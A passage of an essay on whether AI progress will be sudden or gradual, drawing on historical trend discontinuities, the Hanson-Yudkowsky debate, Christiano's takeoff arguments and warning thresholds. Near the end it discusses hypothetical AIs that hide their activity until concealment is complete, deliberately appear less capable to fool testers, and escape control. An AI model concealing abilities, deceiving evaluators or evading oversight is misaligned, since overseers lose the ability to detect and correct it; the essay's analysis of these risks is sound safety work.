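A missile that could cross at all therefore had to break the record by an enormous margin. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* calculates that a jump of less than a century's worth of progress would have required a horizontal speed below 2,314 knots, and a missile that slow comes down within 300 kilometres. Grace raises the possibility that rockets had been improving steadily all along. Their progress was not entirely smooth, since Germany's V-2 set altitude records well ahead of the trend in the 1940s.

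The general mechanism needs two things. The new technology must be improving faster than the old one on the measure that people record, and some entry requirement must keep it out of the records until it is already ahead. Suppose ships do 20 knots and gain 0.2 a year, while aeroplanes start at 20 knots and gain 5 a year but need 16 years to achieve the range. They enter at 100 knots, when ships have reached 23.2. The size of the jump is

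(newcomer's speed − old record) ÷ old technology's yearly gain = (100 − 23.2) ÷ 0.2 = 384 years

Without the range requirement, aeroplanes would have taken the record in the first year with a step of 5 knots, equal to about 24 years of progress at the earlier rate, and then raised it by another 5 knots every year. With the requirement, this faster progress appears in the record as one huge step.

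People who watched only the Atlantic record would not have expected either jump, but anyone who followed the range of aeroplanes or the speed of rockets could have predicted a jump and even estimated its size. Open problems in mathematics have a similar threshold, because a system can't solve even one until it does better than everyone who has already tried and failed.

Nuclear weapons arrived without such warning. Over about a thousand years, explosives had improved from half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to about twice its power. The bomb of 1945 had about 4,500 times its power. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* attributes the jump to a new source of energy. Nuclear weapons release energy from the atomic nucleus, which holds far more than the bonds between atoms that power chemical explosives. There were no weaker nuclear explosives to track,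 and AI Impacts' *What’s up with nuclear weapons?* reports that physicists mostly did not think such weapons plausible until about 1939. The United States then spent $23 billion in 2018 dollars on building them.

Even this jump disappears when measured by cost. In 2014 dollars, an additional nuclear bomb in 1946 cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, while a ton of TNT had cost about $10,500 in 1920. These estimates are rough, and the TNT figure excludes the casing and other parts of a finished bomb, but they provide no evidence that nuclear weapons were at first a cheaper way to cause an explosion. They did, however, allow one aeroplane to carry enough explosive power to destroy a city.

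## Whether uneven progress rules out a sudden change

Whether AI brings a sudden change depends on what the change requires. Similarly, whether the atomic bomb was a sudden advance depends on the measure, because explosive power jumped relative to weight but not relative to cost.

Machines passed people at chess, Go and driving on different dates, usually over many years. It is reasonable to expect them to pass people at everything else in the same way, but this doesn't rule out a single event that transforms the world, because the world can change abruptly while the number of tasks machines do well rises evenly.

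### A hundred tasks

Suppose there are 100 tasks, and machines surpass people at two more of them each year for 50 years. A graph of the share surpassed is a straight line with no jump.

Some outcomes require machines that can do every task. A company that runs without any people needs machines for all 100, so it is impossible in year 49, when machines have passed people at 98 tasks, and possible in year 50. Other outcomes require only one ability. If task 13 is breaking into computer networks, machines can do it better than people in year 7, when they are still worse at 86 of the 100 tasks and nobody would call them "human-level".

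Suppose an outcome needs ten particular tasks, scattered at random through the list. It arrives when machines pass the last of the ten, on average in year 46. Among many such outcomes, about two-thirds would arrive in the final five years, although machines pass no more tasks in those years than in any other five. Steady progress on tasks can therefore lead to many outcomes arriving close together near the end.

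Uneven progress could still include a sudden change if one general system surpassed people at many tasks within a short time. For example, machines might surpass people at two tasks a year for ten years, then a single system might do so at 60 more in two years, and the last 20 tasks might take another ten years.

| What the outcome needs | Steady progress | With the general system |
|---|---|---|
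| Task 13 | Year 7 | Year 7 |
| Task 40 | Year 20 | Year 11 |
| Ten tasks at random | Year 46 on average | Year 18 on average |
| All 100 tasks | Year 50 | Year 22 |

The system masters 60 tasks in two years. At the earlier rate they would have taken 30, so the system is a discontinuity of 28 years. More than half of the outcomes that need only one task arrive in those two years. Yet nine in ten of the outcomes that need ten tasks still lack at least one, and a company without people is another decade away. Language models since 2023 look something like this general system on written tasks, while the work of household robots is among the last 20 tasks.

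### A break, a speed and a date

People who ask whether AI progress will be sudden may want to know whether it will break its earlier trend, how fast it will be, or how soon it will happen. These are separate questions. If progress has doubled every month for years, another doubling continues the trend, but it is extremely fast. A leap worth thirty years of progress would break the trend even if it didn't happen until 2090.

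The usual labels obscure how fast a gradual change would be. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued for a "slow takeoff", meaning that world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. World output now grows about 2.8% a year, which doubles it about every 25 years. Doubling in four years would require growth of 19% a year, nearly seven times the current rate. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that this would still be extremely rapid by historical standards, and that a forecast of AGI within a few years is compatible with gradual progress afterward.

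Forecasters who expect the same steps can also disagree about when they will happen. In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, one forecaster expected AI to take over all coding in 2029 and to reach superintelligence (ability far beyond the human level) about a year later. A colleague expected both steps in the early 2030s, about two years apart. The group has since brought its dates forward to 2027.

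Gradual progress can still be too fast for people to respond to. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares it to Mount Everest, which is steep even though no point on it is much higher than the point a millimetre away. The post discusses a model by Tom Davidson, who estimates that AI will take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year.

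Smooth growth can also look sudden to anyone who notices only its effects. Astral Codex Ten gives the hypothetical example of an AI with an IQ of 0.1 that triples every year. After four years its IQ is 8, and a year later it is 24, which might merit a paper in a minor journal. In the seventh year its IQ goes from 73 to 219 and it transforms society, although its growth rate hasn't changed.

Whether people can keep up depends on how quickly they improve their safeguards. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes the problem as a gap between what AI can do and what people can control. The gap widens whenever AI's ability grows faster than control does, with no need for a jump. But a widening gap doesn't prove that control will fail, because the safeguards may have started with plenty to spare. If both grow at steady rates,

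years until safeguards fall short = spare margin ÷ (AI's yearly gain − safeguards' yearly gain)

Suppose safeguards are 40 points ahead of AI and improve by 10 points a year. If AI gains 12 points a year, people have 20 years to find something better before it catches up. If it gains 50 points a year, they have one year.

The inputs to AI are growing exponentially. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that computing power per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of AI methods threefold. Together, these increase "effective compute" roughly tenfold a year, so it would grow a thousandfold in three years if the trend continued. Nobody knows how much more capable this would make AI. If each further gain in ability needs exponentially more computing power, ability will grow only linearly.

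### Hanson and Yudkowsky on a brain in a basement

In 2008 Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about sudden change in a long series of blog posts, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Both expected machines to become very powerful, but they disagreed about whether one project could outgrow the rest of the world or the whole economy would advance together.

Yudkowsky expected a small team to find a few deep insights and build an AI that could improve itself, a scenario known as "a brain in a box in a basement". Hanson compared this to the business plan of an imaginary company, UberTool, which would use its tools to improve its tools, keep the results to itself, and emerge so productive that it could dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working.

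The nearest real case Hanson knew of was the work of Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. Engelbart saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand professionals. The team did not become radically more productive. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community. Yudkowsky thought the effect of using tools to build better tools was too weak in Engelbart's case to count, because the tools did not improve the minds that designed them.

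Hanson took the disputed scenario to be an AI that grows from unimportance to world domination in about a week. Yudkowsky replied that the AI might need years to reach its critical point, and that an explosion lasting two years would support the argument just as well. Hanson answered that if the AI was visible after one year, the world might have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought that keeping a project secure for two years was difficult but not unprecedented. By then they were arguing about secrecy and reaction time, which matter whether or not progress breaks a trend.

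In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), Yudkowsky argued that once an AI's improvements feed back into its ability to improve itself, progress should either die out or accelerate sharply, because only an exactly right rate of diminishing returns would keep it at a pace people can follow. In a later post in his collection with Hanson, he called the range from a week to a century, or about 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁹ steps for fast processors, a narrow window. One reader of *Hard Takeoff* replied that the process starts at a human pace, because people do the early work of improving the AI and build its hardware.

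So far, the leading AI projects have looked more like Hanson's picture. Several companies use similar methods and hundreds of thousands of chips from the same suppliers, and they often reach the same result at nearly the same time. Google and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores at the same Mathematical Olympiad, and Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP on the same day. But Hanson also expected the first human-like AI to come from copying human brains into computers, and language models have made that look unlikely. Even a lead of a few months could also become decisive if progress speeds up enough.

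Much of the debate was about which past events resemble AI. Hanson counted three changes that greatly sped up economic growth: the arrival of humans, farming and industry. Humans displaced their rivals almost completely. But farming spread about half by farmers moving and half by their neighbours copying them, and Edinburgh helped to start the Industrial Revolution without taking over the world. If that pattern continued, whoever first had advanced AI would gain only a modest lead.

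Yudkowsky instead compared self-improving AI with the origin of life and the start of human design. In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, he predicted that people would settle on a comparison only afterward. They would liken the change to the origin of life if one AI took over, or to farming if the whole economy sped up. Astral Codex Ten illustrates the problem with deliberately absurd comparisons, in which AI will be slow because a computer's case makes it like a turtle, or fast because it is dangerous like a tiger.

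### Would a slightly worse AI matter almost as much?

Christiano argues that change will be gradual because a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so a slightly worse AI will come before an incredibly powerful one. He thinks the slightly worse AI would have almost as large an effect, so the world will already have changed radically by the time the most powerful one arrives.

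In comments from 2021, Yudkowsky accepted that there would be precursors but denied that they would have nearly as much effect as what came after them. He asked which cryptocurrency had 95% of Bitcoin's ideas a year earlier and a tenth of its transactions, or which company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's value. A precursor can contain nearly all of a technology and still not be useful.

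The first nuclear reactor is the clearest physical example, and Yudkowsky describes it in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*. In 1942 physicists in Chicago built a pile from layers of graphite and uranium. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. If each split causes k more on average,

splits after n rounds = splits at the start × kⁿ

In a nuclear chain reaction, k is the average number of new splits that each splitting atom causes. Starting from 1,000 splits, a k of 0.99 leaves almost none after 1,000 rounds, while a k of 1.01 gives about 21 million. The physicist Enrico Fermi calculated that k would reach 1 between layers 56 and 57 of the first nuclear reactor. The 57th layer was much like the others, but adding it let the reaction sustain itself.

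Christiano considers nuclear weapons the biggest exception to a rule that has otherwise worked well. He also argues that self-improvement will not begin abruptly, because an AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before one that is great at it. METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that the mediocre stage has arrived. But a nuclear pile also becomes more active before k, the average number of new fissions each fission causes, reaches 1, so a mediocre stage doesn't rule out a threshold ahead. Fermi knew the physics well enough to calculate which layer would make the pile critical, but nobody can yet do the equivalent calculation for AI research.

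### Does the old record apply to a general learner?

Most of the machines that slowly surpassed people were programs built for a single task. A system that learns many tasks with one method might surpass people at many of them at once. Yudkowsky wrote in 2021 that the systems of the time had only a "weirdly shallow kind of generality", but that systems with a deeper kind could take over whole groups of tasks at once.

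AI Impacts considered one version of the argument, that intelligence depends on a single simple algorithm, so finding it would produce an enormous leap. It replied that people have invented many simple things, yet large jumps in technology are rare. The group would find the argument more convincing with evidence that intelligence is unusually simple even compared with other inventions, and that simple inventions tend to cause jumps.

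AI Impacts also said it would expect more jumps if AI showed at least one substantial discontinuity on a measure that people had already been trying to improve. The surge in solved mathematical problems in 2026 probably qualifies, although its size depends on how one counts earlier solutions.

An earlier result in mathematics had tested the gradual view. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, from February 2022, Christiano gave AI an 8% chance of winning gold at an International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. He wrote that losing the bet would perhaps raise his estimated probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%, and of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%.

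Two experimental models reached a gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* notes that OpenAI described its model as general rather than specialized for Olympiad problems, and the record of slow progress offers the least evidence about general systems. But Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) found that the five problems the models solved were no harder than ones AI could already do, and that the sixth was much harder than anything AI had solved. The gold medals therefore showed that progress had been faster than Christiano expected in 2022, but they are weak evidence that it jumped in 2025.

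On ordinary work, AI's gains look broad but less abrupt. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) used thousands of workers' evaluations of AI on text-based tasks from real jobs. If success falls steeply as tasks get longer, a better model suddenly masters tasks of a certain length, like a crashing wave. Programming tests show this steep fall. On the workers' tasks, success fell much more gently, so better models improved somewhat on both short and long tasks, like a rising tide. This gradual improvement gives more warning than a sudden jump, but leaves fewer kinds of work beyond AI's abilities.

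A general method also doesn't guarantee that skill spreads immediately. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (2026), the first reasoning models became much better at mathematics and code but still couldn't book a flight or organise an event. A senior employee at an AI company concluded that one plausible route to very rapid gains was basically closed. By January 2026, many people were already reconsidering because of new programming agents. The delay still matters because people have more time to react to a system that masters 60 tasks over several years than to one that masters them all at once.

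### Chimpanzees and humans

Evolution may have produced a sudden leap in intelligence. Human brains are three or four times the size of chimpanzee brains and similar in structure, yet humans build cities and spacecraft. Astral Codex Ten notes that the number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, and again between chimpanzees and humans. Only the second increase greatly changed the world. Enlarging an AI model once more might likewise have a far greater effect than all the earlier enlargements.

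The leap from chimpanzee-level to human-level intelligence took about seven million of the roughly 500 million years of animal evolution. The same share of AI's seventy-year history is about one year. Astral Codex Ten calls this comparison very forced, but if it held, chimpanzee-level AI, which could hardly double world output, would come only about a year before human-level AI.

Christiano answers that evolution selected chimpanzees for surviving and reproducing as chimpanzees, not for doing science, so simple changes that would have made them much better at technology could have gone unmade. Astral Codex Ten compares this to a company that designs brilliant products but has no sales department, so its sales leap overnight when it finally opens one. AI developers, by contrast, look hard for anything that makes their systems more useful, so they should find such changes early and progress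 should be smoother.

AI Impacts adds that humans may owe their success mainly to groups. People use language to share inventions and build on one another's work, and a human raised alone might not look so superior. If so, the history of brains is weaker evidence of what happens when one machine becomes slightly more intelligent.

Yudkowsky replied that humans were not bred for useful work either. Evolution selected their ancestors for chipping hand axes and outwitting one another, and the resulting brains could also design nuclear power stations. So at least one small change to a brain greatly increases general ability, and AI developers might find a similar one. In *Hard Takeoff* he called this only a light suggestion of a threshold, since seven million years of evolution is long enough for many separate adaptations.

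As a commenter on *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)* argues, the disagreement therefore depends on whether developers overlook simple improvements. They sometimes do. For example, better software around the same model produced a jump in ARC-AGI-3 scores. But OpenAI found that improvement within months, whereas evolution can leave an opportunity unused for millions of years. Human evolution shows that a leap is possible, but it is weak evidence of how likely one is when thousands of engineers are looking for such improvements.

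### One missing ability

Many abilities can improve smoothly with little effect until the last necessary one arrives. AI Impacts gives the example of boats, which may improve gradually for centuries before one can reach the next island. For AI, the last ability might be long-term memory, reliability or the judgment to choose a research question.

The group replies that people who see a valuable threshold will pay to reach it. Suppose a gun is a hundred times as useful once its bullets travel at 500 metres a second. Manufacturers will build such a gun even if it costs nearly a hundred times as much as a slower one, so bullet speed jumps but value for money hardly changes. The benefits then spread gradually as later guns become cheaper. People can also make up for what a technology still lacks, as they do when they approve code that AI has written.

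This reply works for things people want to buy. It works less well for side effects, such as an AI's ability to escape control, which no customer pays for and perhaps nobody measures. Yudkowsky argues that an AI able to hide 95% of its activity would have reason to do nothing suspicious, since people would probably catch it. Once it could hide everything, it might act, and its behaviour would then change suddenly even though its skill at concealment had improved gradually.

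A hostile AI might also hide its abilities until it no longer needed to. Astral Codex Ten describes a hypothetical AI whose IQ is 200, doubles every six months, and must reach 800 before it can build a decisive weapon. Its best plan is to wait a year and appear less capable than it is. From outside, progress would seem to slow just before the disaster. This argument applies only to an AI that wants such an outcome and can fool the people testing it.

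Regulation could have a similar effect by keeping useful but imperfect AI out of the economy. Yudkowsky expected world output to stay on its trend until the world ended, partly because governments can delay self-driving cars and vaccines but cannot delay an AI that ignores the law. Waymo's history only partly supports this, because regulators have restricted its cars without keeping them off city streets.

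AI Impacts also considered the point where machines go from slightly worse than people to slightly better. In a world built around human work, that small step could be very valuable. The group answered that people vary widely in skill and machines overtake them at different tasks on different dates, so the step doesn't happen all at once. The record of when machines have surpassed people supports this answer for most work. The answer is weaker where one winner takes everything, as in a race to exploit a software flaw before its owner repairs it.

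### Watching for abilities or preparing for one moment

Astral Codex Ten suggests that people who expect a slow takeoff should focus on steering governments and companies, since there will be many chances to correct course. Before a fast takeoff, people would need to finish the technical methods for controlling AI without a similar system to test them on, and the first group to build such an AI may decide how it is used. AI Impacts thinks plans built around that single moment arguably depend on a large discontinuity. Grace (2018), in *Will AI see sudden progress?*, accepts that someone could take over the world without a jump in anything, but thinks a takeover is less likely without one.

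As a third possibility, Genewein and colleagues suggest that if progress continues to accelerate beyond AGI, there may be a series of transformative steps across science and technology rather than a single one. People would then have to prepare repeatedly, with less time for each change than for the one before.

General human level is the wrong threshold to watch for many dangers. An AI that can attack a power grid is dangerous even if it cannot fold laundry. KataGo beat professionals at Go while missing a trap that amateurs could see, so a glaring weakness does not prove that a system is harmless. A weakness prevents a harmful act only if the act requires the ability the system lacks. Separate warning levels therefore make sense for abilities such as breaking into computers, deceiving evaluators and doing AI research.

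AI is reaching some of these levels well before it can do everything people can. Genewein and colleagues mention that OpenAI's AI found, confirmed and drafted repairs for nearly a thousand flaws that could give an ordinary user control of a computer running Linux, a widely used operating system. The same skill is useful to attackers.

The effect of an ability depends on its price as well as on when it first appears. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a given AI task falls fourfold each year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and under $1,000 in ten. A dangerous ability might at first be limited to a few wealthy companies, which can be monitored, and later reach almost everyone without any further improvement in the best models.

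A general system would make warning levels harder to use. Suppose a team needs a month to test one ability properly. If machines pass people at two tasks a year, one team can test both and have ten months left. At 30 tasks a year, as in the example of the general system, three teams are barely enough, and each has less time to act on what it finds. Testers also have to know which abilities to look for, and the tests fail if an AI can hide what it can do.

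Even Christiano, the best-known defender of gradual change, put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three, according to Astral Codex Ten. That is high enough to justify preparing for both fast and gradual change. Having safeguards ready early is useful however quickly AI improves, whereas waiting for a clear warning fails if none comes. But safeguards designed too early may not suit the AI that is eventually built, so their builders also need the tests on weaker systems that defenders of gradual change recommend.
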